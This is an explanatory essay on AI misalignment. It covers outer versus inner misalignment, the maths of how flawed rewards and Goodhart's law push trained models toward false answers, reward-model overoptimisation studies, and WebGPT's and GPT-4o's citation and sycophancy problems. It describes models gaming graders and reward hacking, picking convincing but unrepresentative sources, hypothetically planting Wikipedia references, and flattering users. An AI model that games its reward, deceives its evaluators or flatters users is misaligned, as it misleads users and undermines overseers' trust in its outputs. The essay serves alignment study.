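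The test by generalisation needs a definition of correct feedback. If feedback is correct whenever it rewards good outputs, both scenarios are cases of inner misalignment. But Shah points out that one could count feedback as correct only if it rewards good outputs produced for good reasons. By that definition, the programmers in the second scenario gave bad feedback, because they rewarded useful code that the system had written to deceive them. The second scenario is then a case of outer misalignment, the opposite of what almost everyone had answered.

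### Whether to keep the distinction

Shah advised against sorting failures into outer and inner, except in obvious cases like CoastRunners and CoinRun. Most real failures will mix the two. For example, a company might reward some false answers during training, and its system might then give a false answer on a topic that training never covered. There is no agreed number of bad rewards that would make such a failure outer.

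He thought the ideas were more useful for planning. Developers could decide what good feedback means, build a process that gives it (roughly the outer problem), and then look for new situations in which the system would still act badly (roughly the inner problem). Even for planning, he preferred plainer terms such as "feedback quality" and "data distribution", because he found that "outer" and "inner" misled people.

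Alex Turner also objects to using the distinction for planning. In his essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he criticizes the plan of writing an objective that captures what people want, training a system on it, and making the system care about that objective and nothing else. He argues that both halves of this plan, outer and inner alignment, are harder than they need to be.

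Turner's main example is a system meant to make diamonds. If designers make it care about how many diamonds an expert judge thinks a plan will produce, it cares about the judge's verdict rather than the diamonds themselves, so it will look for plans that fool the judge. The designers then need a judge that a very intelligent system cannot fool, and Turner is 95% confident that any judge they use will have exploitable errors. He adds that nobody has written a safe objective of this kind even for duplicating a single strawberry.

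Turner thinks inner alignment is just as unpromising as outer alignment, because no known mind cares only about the signal that trained it. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not doing what most reliably triggers his brain's reward system. Past rewards helped form his loyalty, but the loyalty is not a desire for reward. Turner argues separately that reward need not be what a trained system seeks, and he compares the training signal to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A dog trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treat helps even though the trainer doesn't value lifted paws for their own sake.

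This is a strong objection to the plan but a weaker one to diagnosing failures. The dog trainer can reward a step towards the goal, but still has to avoid giving treats for biting. Similarly, the company in version A made a mistake when it rewarded false answers, whatever one thinks about perfect objectives, because those rewards taught the system to give them. A reward can still differ from the final goal without doing any harm, as the treat does, so a gap between them isn't enough to show that training will fail. Turner also leaves the hardest part unsolved, as he recognises, because designers would still need to know which rewards produce which motives.

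Byrnes agrees that designers shouldn't treat outer and inner alignment as independent problems with independent solutions, but he still finds the terms useful. He defends them for what he calls "behaviorist" rewards, which depend only on a system's outward behaviour or on the state of the world. With such a reward, a failure is either outer, meaning the system was rewarded for doing the wrong thing, or inner, meaning it was rewarded for doing the right thing for the wrong reasons.

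This amounts to the test by generalisation, where feedback counts as correct if it rewards the right action, whatever the reasons behind it. Under this test, both scenarios in Shah's quiz are inner misalignment, because the programmers never rewarded a bad pull request in training. Version B is also inner, since the company never rewarded a false answer.

In *The technical alignment problem* (last revised in January 2026), Byrnes says that failures sometimes can't be sorted into inner and outer when the reward also depends on what the system is thinking. Suppose the company in version C had a tool that could detect from the system's reasoning whether it was recalling facts or imitating a style. If the reward used that tool, rewarding a true answer that came from imitation would be a mistake in the feedback, and the inner failure would become an outer one. Ngo sees this as an advantage of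 defining failures by cause, because a fault in the rewards is easier to see and correct than a bias inside the network.

Nearly all the rewards in published work on reinforcement learning and language models depend only on behaviour, so Byrnes's version covers almost every failure that people have observed. He doesn't expect this to last, because he believes that behaviour-only rewards would always produce badly misaligned systems in the brain-like AI he studies, and that only rewards that depend on a system's thoughts could avoid this. If he is right, the distinction works best for a kind of training that developers will eventually have to give up.

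Others would merge the two problems. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the whole alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy used for learning, and proposes to reduce it to a problem of generalisation. It notes that this gap can come from the choice of data as well as the choice of what to optimise. Version B fits this description well, since it took both a flawed scoring rule and a narrow set of questions to hide the error.

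### Changing the feedback or changing the data

Telling the failures apart matters in practice because they usually need different repairs. Developers have to correct the training feedback if it was wrong, but if it was right and the system generalised badly, they have to change the training data or something else that affects generalisation.

In version A, the company must stop rewarding the 60 false answers, perhaps by having experts check the answers. Training on more questions scored by the same rule would only teach the system more of the websites' mistakes.

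In version C, the company needs to add training questions for which credible-sounding answers are often false, such as questions on obscure topics where fluent guesses are usually wrong. The raters, who need no improvement, would mark those guesses down, and training would then discourage the system from making them. This kind of repair can work with surprisingly few new examples. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, their system became much better at going for the coin.

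Shah and colleagues found something similar in a game where an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them. In longer episodes, they kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had seen levels with no monsters left, and did not have this problem.

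Version B needs both repairs. If the company adds the 60 missing questions but keeps the website rule, it starts rewarding false answers and turns version B into version A. If it replaces the rule with perfect expert judgement but keeps the same 940 questions, every reward stays the same, and so does the system. A team that had classified the failure as only "outer" or only "inner" could easily make just one of the repairs.

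Neither repair is enough for version D, where the company also has to keep the system away from the file.

Adding the right training data is easy once someone has noticed the failure, but much harder beforehand. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. It could go on booking restaurants after she has asked for video calls. To prevent this, its designers would have had to include a pandemic in the training data, along with every other change in the world that might matter. The examples are also weak evidence of how often such failures happen in practice because, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, researchers designed many of them to produce a failure.

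Some systems may keep learning after deployment, which makes it less clear what counts as training data. Ngo suggests asking how easily new feedback can change such a system's goals. If a few corrections would have stopped the misbehaviour in time, the failure came mainly from the developers' choice of feedback, and he calls it outer. If the goals are hard to correct, the cause lies earlier, in the original training or the system's biases. The stakes also matter, because even perfect feedback arrives only after the system has acted. The company can correct a wrong date in an answer about Roman history the next day, but a correction to false advice about mixing two medicines may come too late for someone who has already followed it.

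## Why training on a flawed reward moves a system away from the goal

A small error in the reward can produce a large error in the system's behaviour, though sometimes the effect stays small. Training repeats the same small adjustment thousands of times, always towards whatever scored higher. If a false answer scores modestly higher than a true one, the system can end up giving the false answer almost every time.

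### What one update does

Reinforcement learning for language models usually relies on policy gradient methods. The model answers a question, and the training algorithm compares the answer's reward with the average reward for that question. It then changes the parameters to make an above-average answer more likely and a below-average answer less likely. In its basic form, the update is

change in parameters = η × (r − r̄) × ∇ log π(y | x)

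Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to question x, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of change in the parameters that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The reward is r, the average reward is r̄, and η is a small number that sets the step size.

The formula includes the size of the reward but not the reason for it. An answer that received a reward of 0.8 because it was true is reinforced as strongly as one that received 0.8 because it linked to a page that a hurried rater didn't open.

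Suppose, again with invented figures, that the company's model has two possible answers to a question. One is true and plainly stated but has no source. The model gives it with probability 0.7, and its reward is 0.6. The other is false but has respectable links. The model gives it with probability 0.3, and its reward is 0.8. The average reward is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.66, so the true answer is 0.06 below average and the false one is 0.14 above. If the policy has just one adjustable score per answer, one averaged step with η = 1 raises the false answer's probability from 30% to about 32%.

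Further training steps make the error worse. As the false answer becomes more common, the average reward rises towards 0.8, while the reward for the true answer stays at 0.6 and so is further below average. With enough steps, the model would give the false answer nearly every time.

### How far the probabilities move

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. The usual measure of that movement is the KL divergence. For each output of the new policy, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average over the new policy's outputs. The result is 0 if nothing has changed. Training then tries to maximise

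expected reward − β × KL divergence

where β is the price of moving. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This means that r − β log(new probability / old probability) must be the same for every answer, which gives

new probability = old probability × e^(r/β) / Z

The number Z only scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. For the two answers above, the odds of the false answer start at 0.3 to 0.7. Its reward is 0.2 higher, so the penalised optimum multiplies those odds by e^(0.2/β). At β = 0.1 that factor is about 7.4, and the odds become roughly 3.2 to 1.

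| Penalty β | Probability of the false answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Every row has the same reward with the same error, and only the optimisation pressure changes. The false answer becomes the more likely one once β falls below about 0.24.

Low penalties also favour outputs that were almost absent before training. Suppose a third answer invents a quotation from a real hospital's website and fools the grader into giving it the full reward of 1. Its probability before training is one in a million. The formula raises this to only about 0.02% at β = 0.05, but to 99.9% at β = 0.01.

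### Goodhart's law

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. People usually quote it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the goal. The four often occur together but differ in how much damage they do.

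The simplest is regressional. Selecting answers for a high score also selects for errors in the score. Suppose an answer's reward R is its real quality G plus an error E, where G and E are independent and normally distributed and E averages zero. How good should one expect an answer to be if it scored r? For some number b, the difference G − bR is uncorrelated with R. The covariance of G − bR with R is Var(G) − b(Var(G) + Var(E)), and this is zero when

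b = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E))

Normal variables that are uncorrelated in this way are also independent, so the score gives no further information about G − bR. The expected quality is therefore

E[G | R = r] = average quality + b × (r − average quality)

Suppose answers average 50 points, and the variance in their scores is 64 from quality and 36 from error. Then b is 64/100, or 0.64, and an answer that scores 70 has an expected quality of 50 + 0.64 × 20, or 62.8. The other 7.2 points, 36% of its apparent 20-point lead, are expected to be luck, perhaps because a rater misread a source in the answer's favour.

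Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this effect. The effect is mild, because choosing answers with higher scores still improves expected quality, though by less than the score rises. An answer that scores 80, for example, has an expected quality of 69.2. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, calls this the easiest form to beat, because one can use Bayes' rule to discount the score.

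In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes outputs into a range where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Suppose the company's reward model learned from answers with one to five citations, and the better answers tended to have more. Training could push the policy to write answers with 40 citations, most of them irrelevant, and the reward model would score them higher still. The reward model may have learned too simple a rule, or the relationship itself may change at the extreme. *Embedded Agency* notes that this change often comes with little or no warning, since there may be no sign of it in the ordinary range.

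Causal Goodhart occurs when a system changes the proxy without affecting what made it a good sign of the goal. Writers who check their facts are more likely to get them right and to cite their sources, so answers with citations tend to be true. If a model learns to add citations to answers it hasn't checked, the citations no longer indicate checking. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher changing students' grades, which doesn't teach the students anything.

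The adversarial kind involves someone with other goals. If the owners of a supplement business learn that AI systems get rewarded for citing medical journals, they can make their sales site look like one. Manheim and Garrabrant call the result a cobra effect when the person setting the measure also offers an incentive. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A policy could itself be the adversary if it were capable enough to work out how its grader scores answers and manipulate the grader.

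### A true score that rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true score changes as optimisation against a reward model increases. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT work, stood in for the humans. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the answer it scored higher was labelled as the better one. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised against each smaller model and tracked the gold score.

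They applied the pressure separately through reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n changes no parameters, but it produces a different policy, with a KL divergence from the original of log n − (n − 1)/n. For 1,000 answers this is about 5.9 nats, the unit for KL divergence with natural logarithms.

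With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves closely:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × log d)

The starting policy scores 0, and the constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and loses the entire gain by d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to 0 at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence, if the formula holds that far. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

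Regressional Goodhart with normal errors can't explain the fall, because the gold score would then keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from extremal Goodhart. Larger reward models had a smaller b under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, which they interpret as greater robustness. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

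They expected larger policies to exploit the reward model faster, but a policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. One of their hypotheses is that this kind of training works like Bayesian inference, with the starting policy as the prior. Like Bayes' rule, the formula for the penalised optimum multiplies an old probability by a factor that depends on new evidence. A larger policy might then only provide a better prior. However, they tested only two policy sizes.

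The experiment measures the gap between a reward model and whoever supplied its labels, but it leaves out another important source of error, the gap between those labels and what people want. In the websites example, the gold model would be a grader who applies the company's rule perfectly, and it would count all 60 of the websites' false answers as successes. The policy could therefore give fewer true answers even while its gold score rose.

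These were GPT-3 models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later studied methods that train a policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the data don't single out one formula. The study does suggest that the problem persists without a separate reward model.

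Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a newer gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons as well as on the KL divergence, a question that Gao and colleagues had left open. They found that the gain over the starting policy grows roughly in proportion to

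√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training may use. The formula explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in their measurements, with datasets of up to 300,000 comparisons.

The formula implies that more optimisation helps only while K is below roughly log M. Beyond that, the comparisons contain too little information to support a further gain, and optimising more risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Collecting more data raises this limit very slowly. If the formula is taken literally, doubling the gain requires making log M four times as large, so a company with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion.

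Aouad and colleagues' result supports the early part of Gao and colleagues' curve, where the gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence. Aouad's formula levels off where Gao's 2022 curves fall, because it describes the best gain the data can support. It doesn't predict how much a policy loses from too much optimization. Aouad and colleagues also took their labels from a model, so their experiment doesn't measure the gap between the labels and human intentions.

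### Sudden failures in more capable agents

The decline in those experiments was gradual, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that it can also be abrupt. They wrote nine deliberately flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID-19, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and playing an Atari game. They trained agents on each flawed reward, made the agents more capable, mostly by enlarging their networks, and scored them with the true reward.

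In five of the nine cases the true reward dropped, and in four of these the drop came with a sudden change in behaviour. In one traffic task, cars from a side road had to merge onto a highway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones kept theirs stopped on the side road. This raised the average speed because most cars were already on the highway, but it left the passengers in the stopped cars stuck.

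Someone who tested only the smaller networks would have thought average speed was an excellent proxy. The proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated in most of the nine cases, so a high correlation did not guarantee that a more capable agent would behave well. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends won't catch every failure.

The COVID-19 case is more debatable. The proxy counted health and economic costs but ignored political ones. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive care use and average restrictions low. This policy earned less true reward because people might resent restrictions when few were visibly ill. Some public health officials would probably still prefer it. It is a failure only because the designers included political cost in their goal.

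The type of flaw also mattered. Only one of the four proxies that measured the right things but gave them the wrong weights did harm, compared with four of the five that measured something different from the goal or measured it in only some places. Nine hand-made examples are too few to establish a rule. Longer training also harmed an Atari agent whose reward put too little weight on smooth movement, even though this flaw had seemed harmless when only network size varied.

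Pan and colleagues' larger networks often did worse on the true reward, but Gao and colleagues' larger policy didn't overoptimise more than their smaller one. This may be because an agent needed a larger network to find the trick with the stopped cars, whereas even the smaller language model could write answers that exploited the reward model.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Designers would like a proxy that makes such failures impossible. Skalse and colleagues define this strictly, as a proxy whose increase never lowers the true reward. Hardly any proxy meets that definition once policies can choose actions at random. The researchers illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen.

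Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy reward that counts the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is still unhackable, because no set of rooms earns more reward than another while being worth less to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would value twice as much.

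Even the two-room reward is unsafe when robots can make random choices. One robot might clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the bedroom on nine days out of ten. The attic robot gets a higher average reward (1 versus 0.9) but provides less value to the owner (1 versus 1.9). Language models choose their outputs at random, with finely adjustable probabilities, so many such reversals are possible.

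A useful unhackable proxy is more likely to exist when the policies come from a fixed, finite list. Skalse and colleagues claimed that one always exists in this case, where "useful" means that the proxy differs from the true reward and doesn't score every policy the same. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding a condition: the policies must not all lie on one line when each is plotted by how often it takes each action in each situation. Two policies always lie on one line, so they fail this condition. A proxy that doesn't put them in the right order either reverses them, which is harmful, or scores them equally, which is useless.

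Under the strict definition, a proxy reward is hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from the true reward, even if training would never move from one to the other. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition, which Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. This definition applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the model before training. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy.

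By this definition, the websites reward is hackable for the strong model, which gives fewer true answers when it learns to copy the sites, but not for the weak model, which gives more. The reward meets the correlation requirement for the strong model, since reward and truth have a correlation of about 0.48 across its original answers. The looser definition is more useful in practice, because a company mainly wants to know whether training will make its model worse.

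### Rewarding the means

Consulting credible websites is a means to finding the truth, and rewarding it as an end in itself can go badly wrong. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show this with an agent that moves between three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the intermediate state gives −1, and the goal state gives a large reward M. The agent has to pass through the intermediate state to reach the goal. It then returns to the common state, where it usually waits a long time before it can try again.

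Suppose M is 100 and each wait lasts 1,000 steps. An agent that keeps returning to the goal earns an average of about 0.1 per step. Now suppose the designers give the intermediate state a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal. The agent can stay there and collect 5 per step, far more than it could earn by going on. But under the true reward, staying there loses 1 per step, the worst possible result.

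Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing means and ends even slightly has this effect in their three-state example, provided the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough. The theorem covers only that example, but they expect the same problem wherever an agent can reach the goal only rarely and can freely repeat a promising step towards it.

Reward models can learn this mistake from human raters. A rater comparing two short clips will often prefer the one that looks more promising. The usual training method assumes the preference reflects only the rewards within the clips. Marklund and colleagues show that when raters choose between single steps in this way, a reward model with enough data learns how promising each state is instead of how rewarding it is.

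*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, describes a case from Christiano and colleagues' experiments. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent that learned from human comparisons climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

Suppose the company builds an agent that searches the web before it answers. Raters watch short stretches of its work and prefer those where it opens a good medical site over those where it opens a forum. They like the medical site because it should lead to a better answer, but the reward model may learn to reward opening such sites whether or not it improves the answer. If the agent can answer each question only once but can open sites indefinitely, it may get more reward by reading than by answering. A limit on searches would prevent the endless reading, but the agent would still have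 a reason to use every search even when it could already answer the question.

### Whether the system has to want reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal above all else. He also argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so people should not interpret it as a measure of how good an outcome is.

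In one thought experiment, a trainer presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the robot's routines for spotting rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn that the button delivers the reward, but it need not try to press the button, since plans about pressing it played no part in the behaviour that earned the reward.

A flawed reward can cause this harm even if neither the robot nor the model wants reward. The policy gradient formula makes the false answer more likely because it scored above average, whether the model was trying to help, copying a style or pursuing no goal at all. A model with no concept of the company's score could still end up giving the false answer 96% of the time.

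Turner's objection does limit how much one can predict from the optimum. Training can only reinforce outputs that occur, and the answer with the invented quotation began with a probability of one in a million. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts. With one answer per prompt, the one with the quotation would have about a 3% chance of appearing at all. A real training run might never produce it, even though the formula gives it a probability of 99.9% when the penalty is low. But reinforcing similar answers could make it more likely, and the run might then produce it.

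Turner's claim about what trained systems will value is more controversial. Critics reply that whenever reward and the task differ, a system that understands its training and aims for reward will outscore one that aims for the task, so training should gradually favour the reward-seeking system. In 2025 Turner added that he had overlooked how much language models have already learned before reinforcement learning begins. They can have thoughts about reward from the start, and he now accepts that RLHF may well reinforce those thoughts. Whether trained systems come to value reward matters for predicting what they will do in new situations, such as whether they would alter their own scores if they could, but both sides can agree that rewarding false answers makes them more common.

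### When a flawed reward does little harm

A flawed reward may do little harm if training optimizes it only weakly. At β = 1, the false answer's probability rose by only four percentage points. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, training on the imperfect reward model improved the gold score at first, so a developer who stopped before the score peaked would have been right to use that model.

A smaller error also does less damage. If the false answer earned 0.62 instead of 0.8, it would lead by only 0.02, and at β = 0.05 its probability would rise to 0.39 instead of 0.96. But the effect depends on the size of the lead relative to the penalty. At β = 0.005, a lead of 0.02 has the same effect as a lead of 0.2 at β = 0.05, and the false answer's probability again rises to 0.96.

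The distribution of errors in the reward matters as well as their typical size. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The strong form is more likely when the tail is long.

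Even rare grading errors can make a larger search give a worse result. Suppose a grader is almost perfect, but a formatting fault adds a huge bonus to one answer in 1,000, regardless of its quality. If the company takes the highest-scoring of 10 answers, the fault appears about 1% of the time, and the chosen answer is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. If it takes the highest-scoring of 3,000, about three answers will have the bonus, and the winner will usually be the best of those. On average, that winner will be less than 1 standard deviation better than a typical answer.

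The company would probably not notice the fault beforehand. If it checked 100 ordinary answers by hand, there would be a 90% chance that none had the bonus, and the grader would look almost perfect.

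## What human raters reward: citations, agreement and persuasion

The company in the websites example is invented, but OpenAI built a system with a similar reward in 2021. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3, searched the web and gave references for its answers, and raters judged those answers largely by how well the references supported them. Although the system is now old, it is still the closest real case, because Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) set out in *WebGPT* exactly what they asked the raters to do and where they thought this could go wrong.

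### How WebGPT earned its ratings

WebGPT used a text-only browser. At each step the model received a written summary of the question, part of the current page and its own past actions. It replied with a command to, for example, search Bing, follow a link or quote a passage. The browser stored each quoted passage as a reference, along with the page's title and domain. After at most 100 actions, the model wrote its answer from the question and the stored passages.

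People first gave the model about 6,000 demonstrations of how to use the browser. Raters then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and gave the one with the highest predicted rating, the best-of-n method that Gao and colleagues later studied.

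Each comparison took a rater about ten minutes. In the full procedure, raters read both answers with their references, rated how trustworthy the sources were, and marked how well the references supported each claim. Nakano and colleagues did not require raters to check for themselves whether claims were true, because they thought this would be difficult and subjective. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. The criteria for the overall verdict began with whether the answer contained unsupported information, followed by whether it addressed the main question, and did not include truth as a separate item.

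A rater could therefore follow the instructions exactly and still prefer a false answer with a good source to a true answer without one. Training used only the overall verdict, so the reward model had to infer how much the sources had mattered.

Raters preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. OpenAI's post about the system described the two as similarly accurate, so greater accuracy probably doesn't explain the preference. WebGPT also beat the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For that test, Nakano and colleagues removed the references and told newly hired raters to check doubtful claims with a search engine. Selecting answers by predicted rating made a difference, since raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of a model trained only on the demonstrations 68% of the time.

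### Sources chosen to convince

Nakano and colleagues argued that raters' work is easier and more consistent when they judge whether an answer's sources support its claims instead of whether the claims are true. But they warned that their procedure gave models an incentive to pick references that raters would find convincing, even if those references did not fairly represent the evidence. A rater sees only the passages the model quoted. If nine reliable pages reject a claim and a tenth supports it, a model can quote only the tenth. Because the quotation is real, comes from a respectable source and supports the claim, even a careful rater may find nothing wrong with the answer.

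Nakano and colleagues expected more capable models to make this worse. They saw early signs of it because WebGPT usually accepted a question's assumptions, and OpenAI's post pointed to some of its answers about boats. They also ran a small test on ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions, asking about each in a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming way. "What percentage of their brain do people use?" is neutral, while "How can I learn to use more than 10 percent of my brain?" is affirming because it presupposes the myth.

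The questions that affirmed false beliefs seemed to get inaccurate answers more often, but 60 questions were too few for a firm conclusion. The models still rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and larger models rejected them more often than smaller ones. A reward model selected every model's answers in the test, so the results could not show whether the ratings had caused the problem or GPT-3 already had it.

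A model that could fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference. WebGPT could only search and follow links, so it had no direct way to do this. Nakano and colleagues thought reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behavior if a model ever happened to try it.

Requiring more sources doesn't solve the problem either. In *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, Dunn tried to get false claims past increasingly strict checks. The strictest required several reputable sources, plus another that the evaluator had to find. The claim "Scientists have conclusively shown the existence of precognition" (paranormal knowledge of the future) still passed. Its direct or indirect support included an entry in the Encyclopaedia Britannica, a CBC news article and two books by academics at respectable institutions. Dunn, not a model, wrote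 the claim to defeat the check, and counted a source as supporting it whenever a reader could reasonably take it that way. The example shows what a conscientious rater might accept, but not how often raters would accept such claims.

### Citations that users like

Search tools that cite web pages are now common, and researchers have much more data on what their users prefer. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 24,000 conversations and more than 12,000 votes over seven weeks in the spring of 2025. They used Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models, and can vote for the one they prefer. The models in this study could search the web.

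Miroyan and colleagues modeled the votes with the same kind of formula that a reward model uses, adding terms for features of the answers. Longer answers won more votes, and so did answers with more citations. They then had a language model check the citations in about 800 of the conversations to see whether each cited page supported, contradicted or was irrelevant to the claim attached to it.

Irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones. The coefficients were 0.27 and 0.29 respectively, so a lead of one unit in either kind, on the study's normalised scale, would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. The irrelevant citations included pages only loosely related to the subject and claims that departed from the page's content. Contradicting citations had no significant effect on the votes, but 800 conversations may be too few to detect one.

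Users were slightly less likely to vote for answers that cited Wikipedia, and slightly more likely to vote for those that cited technology forums, community blogs and social media. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too long and broad for the question, or not recent enough. A company that used these votes as its reward would be training its model towards citing different sites from the encyclopaedias and scientific bodies in the invented example.

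These are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues stress, and answers with many citations may also have been better in other ways. The votes show only what people reward, not what training on their ratings produces. A reward model that predicted these votes well would presumably score answers higher for irrelevant links, and a policy trained on it might learn to add them. Showing this would require training a model on the votes and comparing its citations before and after.

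Audits of finished products measure how often their citations support their claims. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people audit four early tools, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, using two measures. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that its citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statements they are attached to.

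Suppose an answer makes ten statements, each with one link, and only six of the links support their statements. Recall and precision are both 60%. Removing the four bad links raises precision to 100% and leaves recall at 60%, so the answer shows more accurately which statements are supported and is no less informative. A user impressed by the number of links would still prefer the original.

A citation can also name the wrong source. In one case described by Columbia Journalism Review, ChatGPT attributed an Orlando Sentinel article to Time magazine. One case doesn't show how often this happens, and even a full audit can't show whether human ratings caused the errors. The review reports that ChatGPT relies on workarounds when publishers block access to their pages, and these workarounds could produce bad citations even in a system trained without human ratings.

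### Telling people what they want to hear

Raters may also reward an answer for agreeing with them. This can lead to what researchers call sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Much of the later work cites a 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites it for the finding that people sometimes approve flawed answers because those answers are sycophantic, and reports that a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic. But when Sharma and colleagues tested whether their model could mislead people, their prompt told it to deceive them, so that test doesn't show what training had taught the model to do unprompted.

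The best-known case in a product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and on 28 April it began to restore the earlier version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

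OpenAI had trained the model on a weighted combination of several rewards. The update added a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer more agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

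An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the reward from users' thumbs gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs have a weight w and the main reward has the remaining 1 − w, the totals are

candid: 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6 + 0.3w

The candid answer scores higher than the flattering one as long as the weight w is below one third. At a weight of 0.2, the candid answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. At 0.4, the scores are 0.68 and 0.72, so training would favour flattery, although neither the users nor the main reward had changed.

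OpenAI's checks did not stop the release of the sycophantic model. The model did well on the standard tests of behaviour, but none of them measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good results with users. The trial was badly suited to finding a fault in the new reward because both relied on much the same evidence, namely whether users approved of the answers.

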